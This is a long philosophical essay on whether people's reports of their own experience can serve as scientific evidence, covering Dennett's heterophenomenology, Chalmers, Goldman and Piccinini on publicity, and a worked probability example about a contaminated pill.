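The psychologist Max Velmans thinks most of his colleagues already work much as Chalmers recommends. He calls this practice critical phenomenology. The researcher assumes that subjects really have experiences and can describe them, but stays cautious about whether a given description is accurate or complete. She expects to use reports to interpret brain recordings and vice versa, without either replacing the other. She also assumes that she has experiences like her subjects'. For example, someone setting up a masking experiment usually looks at the screen first to see whether the mask hides the word from her.

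In June 2001 Velmans and Dennett argued about this by email, and Velmans (2001) published the exchange as *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*. Dennett had challenged Chalmers to name one reputable experiment that goes beyond his method, heterophenomenology. Velmans responded by asking Dennett to name one that goes beyond critical phenomenology. He predicted that Dennett couldn't, because he argued that the two methods differ only in that critical phenomenologists believe that what they are investigating is real.

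Dennett denied that this was the difference. He wrote that he was sure people have experiences and unsure only what experiences are. He was even willing to call the method critical phenomenology, provided that it stayed neutral on whether a conscious person differs at all from a zombie. When Velmans asked what would be left of consciousness without felt qualities, Dennett compared them to the intrinsic value an American might believe a dollar has on top of what it can be exchanged for. Someone can deny that dollars have this value without denying that dollars exist.

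Velmans replied that pain is not a superstition. A medical database listed more than 148,000 publications on pain and its relief between 1966 and 1998, and doctors still had no valid physiological measure that could replace asking the patient. In a later paper he asked how aspirin could remove a false belief. But Dennett need not say that pain is a false belief. On his view, if Ruth takes an aspirin for her sore knee, stops wincing and complaining, and can get to sleep, her pain has gone. The false belief is that the pain also had an intrinsic quality. Velmans would say that the hurting was the whole reason she took the aspirin. That is a serious objection to Dennett's theory of pain, but it does not show that his method excludes pain research, since pain questionnaires collect the kind of reports he wants.

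Velmans's other examples don't meet Dennett's challenge either. He says that describing Francisco Varela's work with trained subjects in Dennett's terms would be awkward, but an experiment can be awkward to describe in those terms and still be allowed. He also reasonably asks why self-experimentation should count as a preliminary to science and not as part of it, when medical researchers have tested treatments on themselves. Dennett's answer seems to depend partly on where he draws the border of science. But in Velmans's own example the researcher goes on to test other people, which Dennett allows.

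Dennett quotes Chalmers as conceding that, in experiments, whenever Chalmers describes a report as a guide to first-person data, Dennett can describe it as third-person data, and vice versa. Chalmers thinks the two sides differ over how to interpret the results. Dennett concluded that the difference was one of style or emphasis.

### Did she see the word?

Chalmers's own example is research on unconscious perception, which is a good place to look for a difference in interpretation. Suppose an experimenter flashes a word at Ruth and hides it with a mask. She says she saw nothing. The experimenter then shows her two words and asks her to guess which one was flashed, and she is right in 65 of 100 trials. Guessing would give about 50, and luck would produce 65 or more in fewer than one in 500 sets of 100 trials, so her brain must have picked up something.

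One psychologist believes Ruth and concludes that she perceived the words unconsciously. Another thinks she saw them dimly and was too cautious to say so. Chalmers thinks they disagree about a matter of fact, whether Ruth experienced the words. Her denial and her score are both fallible guides to it, as two unreliable thermometers are to a room's temperature. He says that on Dennett's view the debate has little content, because some brain states support reports, others support guessing, and there is not much more to say.

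Dennett answers that this misdescribes him. He leaves the question open only until a theory can settle it or show that it was a bad question.

Suppose neuroscientists learn exactly which processes enable Ruth to report a word and which enable her to guess it, and that in her 100 trials only the guessing processes ran to the end. Chalmers can still ask whether those processes came with any experience. Dennett thinks there is nothing left to ask once the best theory has classified the case. Until then the two can run the same experiments, so Dennett is right that they do not differ over method. But he is wrong to call the difference one of emphasis, because they disagree about what researchers are trying to find out.

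Whether we believe Ruth also affects how we interpret other results. Chalmers reports evidence that people can unconsciously take in the meaning of a single word but not of a longer expression. He regards this as a link between conscious experience and the ability to understand longer expressions. If the people who denied seeing the words had glimpsed them, the results would instead link that ability to seeing words clearly, and would not be evidence about unconscious perception.

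Psychologists have not settled such questions. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), who hold different theories, make ten recommendations for experiments and leave nine issues open. They say the extent of unconscious processing is still hotly debated, partly because researchers measure consciousness in different ways. One common practice is to drop subjects who guess better than chance and study the rest. But some of those who remain will have scored badly by luck, and may have seen more than their scores suggest.

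In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips welcomes most of the recommendations but argues that researchers would still disagree even if everyone followed them, because the field's theoretical foundations are unsettled. Another response, *If consensus on studying unconscious processing is the answer*, recommends working out a better definition of what counts as conscious.

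The dispute gives some support to each side. Psychologists who argue about which measure better indicates conscious perception are behaving as Chalmers says they do, and not as if they were comfortable with Dennett's neutrality. But critical phenomenologists accept reports unless they have a specific reason for doubt, and the psychologists cannot agree whether a score of 65 is such a reason. Chalmers's rule does not settle the question, and they seem to need a theory before they can answer it, as Dennett says.

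### Starting from two people

The philosopher Daniel Hutto thinks Chalmers and Dennett both start in the wrong place. Hutto (2005), in *Turning hard problems on their heads*, accuses Chalmers of treating experiences as inner objects that a person inspects and then reports on. He especially criticises Chalmers's suggestion that colour experiences might be built out of simpler "proto-qualia". He says that people's ability to judge hue, saturation and brightness separately shows only that they have these three abilities, not that an experience of green has three parts.

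Hutto also objects that reports about inner objects would have no independent standard of correctness. He quotes Chalmers as accepting that certain beliefs formed just by attending to the quality of an experience cannot be false. In Hutto's view, attending to something does not by itself establish what would count as getting it right, which was Wittgenstein's point about the diary.

This is a strong objection to Chalmers's theory of those special beliefs, but his defence of first-person data doesn't depend on them. In the 2004 paper he says people's judgments about their experience are fallible. And Ruth learned the word "green" from grass and traffic lights, not by attending to afterimages, so other people can correct her if she misuses it.

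Hutto argues against Dennett that experiences are not beliefs. He uses one of Dennett's own examples, a display in which black dots move across a stationary yellow blob and the blob seems to move with them. Dennett says that the viewer merely judges that the blob moves. Hutto points out that when the viewer learns the truth, she says that it only looked as if it moved. She is taking back her claim that the blob moved and explaining that she made it because the blob looked that way to her. A psychologist who stays neutral about how things look therefore discards the explanation of the viewer's mistake.

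Hutto's account suits the blob better than the afterimage. Ruth never thought there was a green square on the wall, so she has no claim to take back when she says she sees one. She seems to be just describing how things look to her. Hutto says that "looks" works as he describes in many cases, which leaves room for exceptions, but afterimages, ringing ears and pains are a large part of what psychologists ask people about.

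Hutto would start from people talking to each other about things they can both see, rather than from one person's inner view or an outside view of her behaviour. Hut and Shepard also consider beginning with "I and you". On this approach, Ruth's friend understands her report because they have long used "green" for the same leaves, and she can describe her afterimage to him as looking like one of those leaves. This is a plausible account of how he understands her, and it suits Chalmers's second move, since scientists have to understand a report before they can trust it.

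## Must scientific evidence be public at all?

Dennett accepts the rule that scientific evidence must be public, so he treats people's words as the data. Chalmers argues that researchers can share first-person data by believing what other people report. Goldman would drop the rule. He thinks psychologists already ignore it whenever they rely on a subject's introspection.

### What psychologists do

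Ludwig and Michel (2019), in *Les données en première personne et l'expérimentation en psychologie*, set out his argument in steps. With the privacy of introspection on a line of its own, it runs:

1. Psychologists rely heavily on first-person data.
2. The best explanation is that they use introspection to justify their hypotheses directly.
3. Introspection is a private method.
4. So psychologists use a private method to justify their hypotheses.

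Goldman can move from line 4 to giving up the publicity requirement only if he assumes that when a rule about good science condemns a large body of research, the rule is probably wrong. That assumption is sensible if the research is successful, but not if it is merely common, because by that standard the work of Titchener's laboratory would have counted as good science in 1905.

Line 1 is hard to deny. *The overlooked ubiquity of first-person experience in the cognitive sciences*, a review of experimental methods, found that researchers use reports of experience in many kinds of experiment, including some that make no explicit reference to experience.

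Ludwig and Michel reject line 2. They quote Goldman as writing that researchers who trust their subjects treat the mental facts they learn about as data to explain, or as evidence for and against hypotheses. In their view, he confuses studying a practice with relying on it. An anthropologist can study a magic ritual without using magic to support her conclusions, and a psychologist can study people who introspect without basing her conclusions on introspection.

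They test this on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. The experimenter changes the length of one line, asks each time whether the two seem different, and finds the length at which the answers change. Recent textbooks describe the result as a change in how the subject classifies the lines, without mentioning sensations. On this account, the evidence is how the subject classifies the lines, which anyone in the room can observe.

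This describes well what the experimenter writes down, but the comparison with magic is misleading. The anthropologist's conclusions hold whether or not the magic works, whereas the psychologist's depend on introspection working. If her subject's answers had nothing to do with how long the lines looked, she would not be measuring an illusion. Goldman is right that she relies on her subject's introspection, but that alone doesn't make her evidence private. Astronomers rely on telescopes to focus starlight, which they can't do themselves, and astronomy still counts as public.

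### A weaker rule

Someone who gives up the publicity requirement might still insist that other people be able to publicly establish a private method's reliability. A sniffer dog would meet this condition. Its handler can't smell the explosive, but she can hide samples in 50 of 500 suitcases and count how often the dog sits beside the right ones.

Goldman rejects this rule too. One problem with it comes from William Alston's *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), which Goldman cites. Nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception somewhere. If you check your eyesight against a measurement, you or somebody else still has to look at the ruler. If a method gave evidence only after someone had validated it, perception would never give any, and neither would any method that people test by looking, such as using the dog. So it seems that some methods must give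 evidence just by being reliable, before anyone has shown that they are. Introspection may be one of them, since tests of what people experience nearly always depend on somebody's report.

A defender of the rule can exempt perception, memory and reasoning, because nobody can do without them, and require validation for everything else. The question is then whether introspection also deserves an exemption. In its favour, it is hard to see what else could provide information about pains and afterimages. But the record of introspection includes the dispute between the Cornell and Würzburg laboratories, while perception has a long record of agreement between observers, although people had to use perception to compile that record.

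Ludwig and Michel add that a reliable method is not enough to win an argument in science. Scientists accept testimony, but they want to know who the witness is and be able to check her credibility. Suppose Ruth judges her afterimages perfectly, but nobody, including Ruth, can show that she does. If reliability is all that matters, her report that the square is green is excellent evidence. But the psychologist who expected red can't distinguish her from someone who is confidently wrong, so he has little reason to change his mind.

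### The trouble with auras

Piccinini thinks that a science without the publicity requirement would have to admit pseudo-science. He calls a method public if different investigators can use it to answer the same questions and get the same data when they do. Goldman attacks a very similar definition, so the two disagree mostly about whether reports of experience meet the requirement.

Piccinini argues that when a community tolerates private methods, investigators ask the same question, get different answers, and have no agreed way to decide between them. He calls this epistemic divergence. For example, people who see coloured halos around others say that auras exist, and everybody else says they don't. If private methods were legitimate, he says, the study of auras would be part of science, and we would have to rely on the gifted people who can see them.

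Introspection is less prone to divergence than this comparison suggests. If Ruth stares at the red square and sees green while her friend sees blue, they don't disagree, because each is describing their own experience. A conflict arises only when one of them generalises, as Titchener and Bühler did about thought. Ludwig and Michel draw on the philosopher Eran Tal to explain why Titchener and Bühler's conflict was so hard to resolve. When two measuring procedures give different results, either one is in error or they are measuring different things. Researchers can usually find out which by correcting the errors they know about, but the introspectionists had no public procedure for correcting an observer. This is a serious problem for psychologists, who mostly want to know about people in general.

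Writers have sometimes exaggerated how far the early laboratories diverged. Edwin Boring's totals make it look as if Titchener's laboratory found nearly four times as many distinct sensations as Külpe's, but Ramm (2018) points out in *First-Person Experiments* that Külpe's total leaves out smells, because Boring gave no number for them. The two lists are close where they can be compared. Each has four tastes, and the counts of tones, 11,063 and 11,600, differ by about 5 per cent.

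Ramm, a philosopher, also doubts that the aura method's only flaw is its lack of publicity. Aura watchers haven't ruled out simpler explanations of what they see, including afterimages, which are likely after staring at anything for thirty seconds. He cites a study that asked people who claimed to see auras how many people were in a completely dark room. They did no better than chance. This test could refute a single aura watcher even if nobody else had ever tried the method.

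Suppose everyone who stared steadily enough saw a coloured fringe around the person they were looking at. The aura method would then be public by Piccinini's definition, and auras would still not exist. So a public method can mislead everyone who uses it. But the dark-room test doesn't show that psychologists can do without other observers, because it works only if somebody else knows how many people are in the room. Nobody knows a similar fact that could be used to check Ruth's description of her square.

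### The lone astronomer

Goldman and others object that the publicity requirement is too strict, because scientists accept many observations that nobody has repeated, such as a flash that only one astronomer saw. Piccinini replies that scientific data must be reproducible but need not have been reproduced. We are confident that other astronomers would have seen the flash if they had been watching, because many of them have learned the same methods and usually agree when they use them. People who see auras, by contrast, can't teach their method to unbiased observers.

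Ruth's afterimage on a particular Tuesday will not come back either. If she is the observer, nobody else could have seen it, so her datum fails even this relaxed version of the requirement. If the observer is a psychologist who asks Ruth what she sees and writes down "green", the datum passes, because another psychologist in the same room would have written down the same word. Whether first-person data are public therefore depends on who counts as the observer. Piccinini says the observer is the scientist. He attributes the opposite view partly to the old introspectionists and partly to people's attachment to their self-knowledge.

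Scientists sometimes serve as their own subjects. In 1668 the French physicist Edme Mariotte wanted to know how well people see with the part of the eye where the optic nerve enters. The prevailing view was that this spot was the most sensitive. Ramm describes how Mariotte put a small white disc on a dark background at eye level and a larger one, four inches across, lower down and to the right. He closed his left eye, kept his right eye fixed on the small disc and walked backwards. At about ten feet the large disc disappeared, and he discovered the blind spot by judging his own experience.

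Ramm argues that an experiment like this could count as science even if only one person had done it, because Mariotte kept everything else constant while he changed the distance. Ramm quotes Piccinini as agreeing with Dennett that research by a lone investigator on himself "is no scientific method". But Piccinini's answer about the astronomer seems to apply to Mariotte too. Anyone with two paper discs could have repeated the experiment, so the result was reproducible from the start. If an astronomer may read his own telescope, it isn't clear why Mariotte can't record his own report. Mariotte might have fooled himself, which is a good reason for other people to repeat the experiment, but so might the astronomer.

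### The subject as an instrument

Piccinini (2009), in *First Person Data, Publicity and Self-Measurement*, argues that first-person data are public, and that both their critics and their defenders wrongly assume they are private. Critics conclude that the data don't belong in science. Defenders conclude that science must accept private evidence, because the data are indispensable. On Piccinini's account, the subject is a measuring instrument, her report is the instrument's reading, and the scientist is the observer. He calls this self-measurement because the instrument measures itself.

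He describes the procedure in a comment under *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*. The subject makes a report and an observer records it. Then an observer extracts data from the record, using assumptions about what we can learn from such reports.

Suppose Ruth presses a key 12.0 seconds after looking at the wall, to show that the green square has gone. The psychologist knows from earlier tests with real lights that Ruth takes about 0.3 seconds to respond when a light goes out, so the psychologist records 11.7 seconds. Ruth neither reported nor believes that figure, and she may never hear of it. Astronomers did much the same when they corrected one another's timings for the personal equation.

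An instrument can also measure something other than what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists who study well-being ask people how strongly they agree that, for example, their life is close to their ideal. Ludwig and Michel describe how Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack found that the answers depended heavily on what people had in mind at the time and on whom they compared themselves with. Schwarz and Strack concluded that the questionnaire measures people's current feelings rather than a lasting attitude to their lives. The mistake was in how psychologists had interpreted the questionnaire, not necessarily in what the subjects reported.

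*How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (Piccinini 2010) reaches this account by making six changes to Dennett's method. The most important is to give up neutrality. Dennett's psychologist records that Ruth believes she sees a green square and leaves it open whether she does. Piccinini's psychologist uses the most plausible assumptions she can make about what Ruth's reports reveal to infer that Ruth is seeing green, without first attributing to her a belief about it. She also allows that Ruth can be wrong about how things seem to her, uses other behaviour as well as reports, and sets consciousness aside. Piccinini points out that researchers use first-person data to study problem solving and schizophrenia as well as consciousness.

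Piccinini's psychologist takes a risk that Dennett's avoids, since Ruth might believe she sees green and be mistaken. But scientists take this kind of risk whenever they use a thermometer and record the temperature of the water instead of the height of the mercury. Piccinini's approach also resembles what Velmans recommends, although Velmans starts by trusting reports in general, while Piccinini wants researchers to find out which mental states they can learn about from each kind of report.

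The obvious objection is that Ruth knows her own mind better than any psychologist does. Piccinini agrees that her access to it is more direct, but denies that it is more accurate. A psychologist who can question Ruth has her reports, as well as evidence she lacks and fewer biases about her. He adds that people go to counsellors partly to have their misconceptions about themselves corrected. This argument is convincing for a person's motives or character, but less so for an afterimage, because if Ruth notices a faint shimmer at the edge of the square and doesn't mention it, the psychologist knows less than she does.

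In another comment on *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, Chalmers says he thinks first-person data are public if "public" means communicable. He adds that they may still be private in the sense that the subject knows about her experience directly and others know about it indirectly, but that this doesn't prevent scientists from using them. Piccinini grants that the subject's access is more direct, so their remaining disagreement about the data is quite small.

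Anna-Mari Rusanen objects in the same discussion that the publicity requirement used to be that other people can understand what an observer means by her words. She appeals to Wittgenstein and concludes that a report can't inform the public about a private state. This argument is too strong if it applies to Ruth's afterimage, because Ruth's friend can hand her a colour chart and she can point to the patch that looks most like the square.

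### Who can test the instrument?

You can test a thermometer you don't trust by putting it in the same water as a good one. Feest accepts that subjects' reports are public but doubts that anyone can test a subject this way, since no second instrument can measure the same experience.

According to *From phenomenology to the self-measurement methodology of first-person data* (Piccinini and Maley, 2014), the philosopher Ruth Millikan goes further and argues that no method can check whether our ideas about experience are about anything at all. The properties we think our experiences have may not exist, like phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things.

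Piccinini can answer that scientists often test instruments indirectly, as Ramachandran and Hubbard tested synaesthetes without seeing their colours. Such tests work well when an experience affects something besides the report. But Feest's doubt remains if two accounts of Ruth's green square agree about everything she can do and differ only about exactly how the green looks to her.

But Feest thinks that philosophers worry too much about whether reports are true. Scientists who agree that their subjects' reports are accurate can still disagree about what the reports show, partly because experimenters have to work hard to get clear ones. If you turn a coin 60 degrees away from you, it projects an ellipse onto your eye that is half as wide as it is tall. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people have no stable answer to whether the coin looks round or elliptical. The philosopher Gary Hatfield replies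 that people answer fairly consistently after an experimenter tells them not to report the shape they know the coin has or the shape they know it projects. Feest finds this reply convincing, but it brings back her worry that experimenters choose instructions to suit what they expect.

Her example is the dispute between the Gestalt psychologists and the followers of Wundt. The Wundtians believed that complex experiences consist of simple sensations that people don't normally notice, so they designed experiments to isolate those sensations. Ramm reports that introspective psychologists had observers look at objects through a hole in a card, which hid the surroundings. A plate seen at an angle then looked elliptical, and the psychologists took this ellipse to be the pure sensation. The Gestalt psychologists, including Wertheimer, believed that people experience organised wholes from the start,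 so on their view the card had produced the ellipse.

Neither side accused the other's subjects of misreporting. Wolfgang Köhler, a Gestalt psychologist, wrote in 1947 that when he used the introspectionists' methods he often had the same experiences as they did, but he didn't think these were truer than the ones he had without the card. His colleague Kurt Koffka had pointed out in 1923 that the Gestalt experiments were artificial too, because a person asked to describe an experience is no longer having it in the ordinary way.

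Feest argues that no report could have settled this. If subjects said that the plate looked round without the card, a Wundtian could answer that they hadn't noticed the elliptical sensation, or that an unconscious error of judgment had covered it up. Wundt saw nothing wrong with unnoticed sensations, since nobody perceives atoms either. Köhler had complained in 1913 that these two explanations were too easy. Psychologists had no independent way to tell when they were entitled to use them, so the explanations could protect the theory from almost any result. Feest doesn't say whether this objection to the theory was correct, but she thinks Köhler was right to look beyond the data.

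This is awkward for Piccinini's defence of publicity. Looking through a hole in a card is a public method by his definition, since psychologists on both sides used it and often got the same result. Yet they still reached the kind of deadlock that the publicity requirement was supposed to prevent. He can reply that he required methods to be public but never claimed that public methods guarantee agreement about theories. That is fair, but it means that the requirement helps scientists agree about what their subjects said, which is less than the story of the auras suggests.

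The older quarrel about thought without images may have been a deadlock of the same kind. Ramm cites a 1993 paper by C. K. Monson, who argued that the raw reports from different laboratories were very similar, but that psychologists coded them differently to suit their theories. If so, the reports were more public than the textbooks say, and the disagreement began when psychologists classified them.

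### Does the answer change any experiment?

Schwitzgebel thinks that very little depends on this debate. In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), he and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt interview a woman about what she was experiencing when a beeper went off at random times. Asked whether this is a first-person or a third-person method, Schwitzgebel says that he doesn't know and doesn't much care. He can't find any study that Goldman or Chalmers would permit and Dennett would forbid. He thinks the important question is when, and how far, people's reports can be trusted.

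Piccinini agrees that this is the central question, but he thinks the two views imply different ways of guarding against error. If first-person data are private, only the subject can take precautions. Phenomenologically minded followers of Francisco Varela, for example, asked subjects to suspend their ordinary beliefs about how experience relates to the world. Piccinini doubts that most people can do this. An experimenter can't tell whether they have done it, and the effort may distract them from the task. If the data are public, scientists have to look for sources of error themselves, as they would with any instrument.

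The views also differ about contradictions. Piccinini reads Goldman as holding that researchers can reject first-person data only when a subject contradicts herself. But he reports that, according to Hurlburt, subjects often contradict themselves. Suppose Ruth says on Monday that her square was green and on Tuesday that the same square was blue. A researcher who threw out both reports would lose useful information, because one of them is probably closer to the truth. Piccinini would ask Ruth more questions, look for independent evidence and repeat the experiment. This might show that she was using both words for the same turquoise.

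It isn't clear that the people Piccinini criticises have to accept the rules he gives them. Goldman denies that scientists must validate a method publicly before they use it, but someone can deny that and still welcome a public check when there is one. Chalmers says explicitly that psychologists can use third-person data to check introspection, and Piccinini concedes that when Varela's followers run experiments, the experimenters look for errors in the usual way. So Schwitzgebel seems to be right that the two camps allow the same studies.

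But people who believe that nobody can check their data may be less careful with them. Piccinini's example is a 2002 study by Antoine Lutz and colleagues, who grouped trials by how subjects described their experience and compared brain recordings across the groups. He complains that the paper does not report how often subjects gave each description, how many people sorted the descriptions, how well the sorters agreed, or whether they knew the hypothesis. He recommends that two people who don't know the hypothesis sort the descriptions separately.

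Suppose two assistants each sort the same 20 descriptions into two groups of ten and agree on 14 of them. That is only four more than they would agree on, on average, if they sorted at random. A reader who sees only the final groups can't tell whether the differences between them come from the subjects or from the sorting.

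## Can an experience be evidence for its owner but not for others?

The publicity requirement is a condition on what a community of investigators accepts as evidence, and Goldman and Piccinini were arguing about that community. What one person should believe, given everything she has observed, is a separate question. Someone who fully accepts the requirement must still decide what to believe about her own aching knee. Writers on first-person data often answer one question as if that settled the other.

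Philosophers' accounts of evidence also differ on this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell tended to think that evidence consists of sense data, the items in a person's present consciousness, while the logical positivists thought that the evidence for a theory consists of observation statements. On Russell's account, Ruth has evidence that nobody else can have, whereas people can write down and share observation statements.

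### What to admit and what to believe

In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated what is now called the principle of total evidence, which holds that a person working out how probable a hypothesis is should use everything she knows that bears on it. The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason for this in 1967 by proving that someone making a choice can never expect to do worse by looking at more evidence first, if looking takes no money, time or effort. So a person needs a special reason to ignore an observation she has already made.

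A community often has such reasons. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, imagines that a police commissioner tells you in confidence who runs organised crime in your city. The tip is strong evidence, so you would be foolish to insult the man he names. But a court should not imprison anyone on the tip alone, because commissioners who could jail people on their word would come to accuse more and more innocent people.

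In *Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace count an observation as evidence about a hypothesis if it is more likely, or less likely, when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Yudkowsky thinks science also has a narrower standard. He mentions that he is wearing white socks as he writes. His readers can reasonably believe him, and he could testify to it in court, but he doesn't count it as a scientific statement because nobody can run an experiment to verify it. He regards the extra conditions that courts and scientists impose as practical choices, like the convention of publishing results when p is below 0.05.

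A commenter asked him whether a paper about a single supernova would then not count as science. He replied that the data are scientific evidence, because astronomers can use them to generalise about supernovae, but that the sighting itself is a historical fact. Ruth's report that she saw a green square on a particular Tuesday can have the same status.

A rule about what journals should print is therefore compatible with the principle of total evidence. But it doesn't give Ruth a reason to disregard what she saw, or her friends a reason to treat her account as worthless.

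### Bensinger's complaint about Dennett

Bensinger (2019) applies this distinction to Dennett in *A simple sketch of how realism became unpopular*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. In the discussion below the post, he accepts that people may call introspective evidence unscientific and that some of it is weak, but he thinks nobody should discard evidence just because it is hard to share. When another member, Said Achmiz, recommends heterophenomenology as the solution, Bensinger answers that Dennett uses the norms of science to dismiss the claim that a scientist studying consciousness should count how her own visual field looks to her as a further fact to explain, though those norms have nothing to do with that claim.

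Bensinger is an illusionist, like Dennett, and agrees with him that Chalmers is wrong about experience, but thinks Dennett gives the wrong reason. In his view, the right reason is that people's senses have proved more reliable than their introspection, and that people are bad at telling when their introspection is working. He imagines aliens whose introspection is more reliable than their senses. They know by introspection exactly how their sense organs work, and can deduce that their eyes are accurate only when they wear blue sunglasses at night. Such creatures could reasonably build their science on introspection.

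Achmiz replied that Dennett cares about scientific norms only because he thinks they are good advice for individuals too. Everyone agrees that introspective claims need extra support, and heterophenomenology is a way of providing it. But Achmiz thought the bare fact that he experiences what he experiences needed no proof, so it required no method.

Achmiz is probably right about what Dennett intended, but Bensinger is right that the argument should be about probabilities. His own reason applies to Ruth as much as to her listeners. If introspection often goes wrong, she should be less confident about her own experience, whether or not she can share it. Her listeners have a further reason for caution, because her words may not match what she thinks she experienced. A rule that excludes private evidence doesn't separate these two reasons or consider how strong each one is.

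### Tingling fingers

An example with invented numbers can show how much weaker the evidence is for a listener. Ruth takes a pill from a new batch, which had a 1 per cent chance of being contaminated, and her fingertips begin to tingle. Half the people who take a contaminated pill feel a tingling, as does one in 200 of those who take an uncontaminated one. Her doctor can't feel the tingling, so he has to ask her about it. When asked, 95 per cent of people who feel a tingling report one, and so do 4 per cent of those who don't, perhaps because the question suggests it to them.

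1. Ruth's tingling is 100 times likelier if the batch is contaminated (0.5 against 0.005). The odds of contamination were 1 to 99, so for her they become 100 to 99, or about 50 per cent.
2. The doctor has only her report. The chance of a patient reporting a tingling is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.495 if the batch is contaminated, and 0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.04 = 0.045 if it isn't. The report is about 11 times likelier if the batch is contaminated, so his odds become 11 to 99, or about 10 per cent.
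3. A patient who has never met Ruth takes a pill from the same batch and independently reports the same thing. The doctor multiplies by 11 again and reaches about 55 per cent.

After two reports, the doctor is slightly more confident than Ruth was when her only evidence came from her own fingers. If Ruth hears about the other patient, she can use that report too, and her confidence reaches about 92 per cent.

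How much the doctor learns from the second patient depends on whether the two reports are independent. Suppose all the false reports come from a nurse who, one day in 25, asks everybody, "Your fingers are tingling, aren't they?" On those days every patient says yes, and on other days only people who feel a tingling report one. The doctor knows about the habit but not which days it affects, and a single report still provides the same evidence as before. But the chance that two patients on the same day both say yes is now about 0.256 if the batch is contaminated and 0.040 if it isn't. The ratio is 6.4, so the doctor's probability that the batch is contaminated is 6 per cent, lower than after Ruth's report alone.

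The second report lowers the doctor's confidence because even a contaminated pill makes only half the people who take it tingle. If two patients out of two say yes, the nurse becomes a more likely explanation. If ten out of ten say yes, the doctor's confidence is back at 1 per cent.

In these terms, an experience is unshareable to the extent that people would report it without having it. Nearly all the drop from Ruth's 50 per cent to the doctor's 10 per cent occurs because 4 per cent of people without a tingling report one. If everyone who felt a tingling mentioned it, the doctor's ratio would only rise from 11.1 to 11.6. If only one in a thousand people without a tingling reported one, his ratio would be 83 and his probability about 46 per cent.

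The rate of false reports can also depend on what the community does with the reports it receives. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a police commissioner's word would be less believable if it were enough to put someone in prison. Likewise, if the manufacturer paid compensation to everyone who complained of tingling, more people would complain, and the doctor would have to give each complaint less weight.

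A report can't help us choose between hypotheses if people would make it equally often whichever was true. This is rarely a problem with reports of tingling, but it is with the hypothesis that green looks to Ruth the way red looks to her friend. Bensinger suggested that people can sometimes get round such limits by using prompts to produce the same experience in someone else. Achmiz asked how anyone would know that it was the same. A musical friend had once played him some chords and was astonished by his description of what he heard. It turned out that Achmiz has trouble perceiving pitch. His example shows that a prompt may not affect everybody alike. But the two friends discovered the difference by comparing descriptions, so they were able to share this part of their experience.

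### William James and the mystics

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James held that mystical states have a right to be absolutely authoritative for the people who have them, but that nobody else has a duty to accept them uncritically. He said his own constitution shut him out from such states almost entirely. He defended the mystics by arguing that everyone else's beliefs rest on the same kind of evidence, since we trust our senses because they present things to us directly.

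That is a good reason for a mystic to take her experience into account, but not to give it absolute authority. How much she should conclude from it depends on how likely she would have been to have it if her belief were false. James had inhaled nitrous oxide and been struck by the sense of deep insight it gave him. If gas or fasting can make people feel united with God whether or not there is one, the feeling is weak evidence even for the person who has it. Ruth's tingling was strong evidence because few people tingle without the contaminant, not because the fingers were hers.

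James also noted that mystical states are brief and that memory reproduces them imperfectly. A year later, the mystic has to rely on what she remembers, much as the doctor relies on what Ruth tells him, so she has lost some of her advantage over other people.

Defenders of mysticism often point out that mystics agree with one another. James answered that an appeal to numbers has no logical force, and that mystics agree less than people suppose. The first part of his answer is too strong, because a second independent patient rightly moved the doctor from 10 per cent to 55. But mystics who have read the same scriptures and had the same teachers are less independent, like patients of the same nurse. James was right that outsiders needn't accept mystics' reports uncritically, but that doesn't mean they should ignore them. The doctor shouldn't believe that the batch is contaminated just because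 Ruth's fingers tingle, but he would be wrong to stay at 1 per cent.

### How sure can the owner be?

Ruth's probability of 50 per cent depended on the assumption that she never mistakes anything else for tingling. If she does so one time in a hundred, and also misses a real tingling one time in a hundred, then her belief that her fingers tingle is only 34 times as likely if the batch is contaminated as if it is not, and her probability of contamination should be 25 per cent. The strength of her evidence therefore depends on whether people can be wrong about their own experience.

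*Could Introspection Be Unreliable* argues that no experiment could show that introspection is unreliable, because scientists' own observations are also private experiences, so they would be discrediting their own evidence. This argument seems too strong, since Dennett could reply that a psychologist can trust her eyes without trusting her introspection. But the paper rightly points out that critics of introspection sometimes complain both that nobody can test its claims and that tests have shown many of them to be false, which is inconsistent if they mean the same claims.

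*The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers, 2003) defends a narrower kind of certainty. When Ruth attends to her green square, she can think "it is like *this*", where "this" gets its meaning from the colour she is attending to. If the colour had been different, her thought would have had a different meaning, so the thought fits whatever colour is there. Chalmers calls this thought a direct phenomenal belief and concludes that it cannot be false.

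A sentence such as "'green' has five letters" contains the word it is about. Philosopher Katalin Balog thinks a thought can similarly contain the experience it is about. David Papineau held such a view in 2002 but later moved away from it. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, he discusses a difficult case for this view, the thought "I am not now having or imagining THAT experience". If thinking about an experience always included an example of it, this thought could never be true, yet someone whose toothache has ended seems able to think it truly. Chalmers avoids the problem by allowing that people also have lasting concepts of experiences, which they can use when the experience is over.

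The guarantee does not cover thoughts that use lasting concepts, and most of people's beliefs about their experience are of this kind. "I am in pain" and "this looks red" apply concepts the person already had, and she can misapply them. A man who expects to be burnt may briefly take a cold touch for a hot one. On Chalmers's view, he is right that it feels like *this* but wrong that *this* is heat. A person can also wrongly believe that she is not having some experience, or that two shades she is attending to are the same.

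David Armstrong's classic objection, from 1963, is that a judgment about an experience is distinct from the experience, so either can exist without the other. The answer is that the judgment can contain the experience. In *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, Barz compares this to a wooden cross, which is distinct from its horizontal bar but cannot exist without it. If the experience is part of Ruth's judgment, the judgment can't occur without it.

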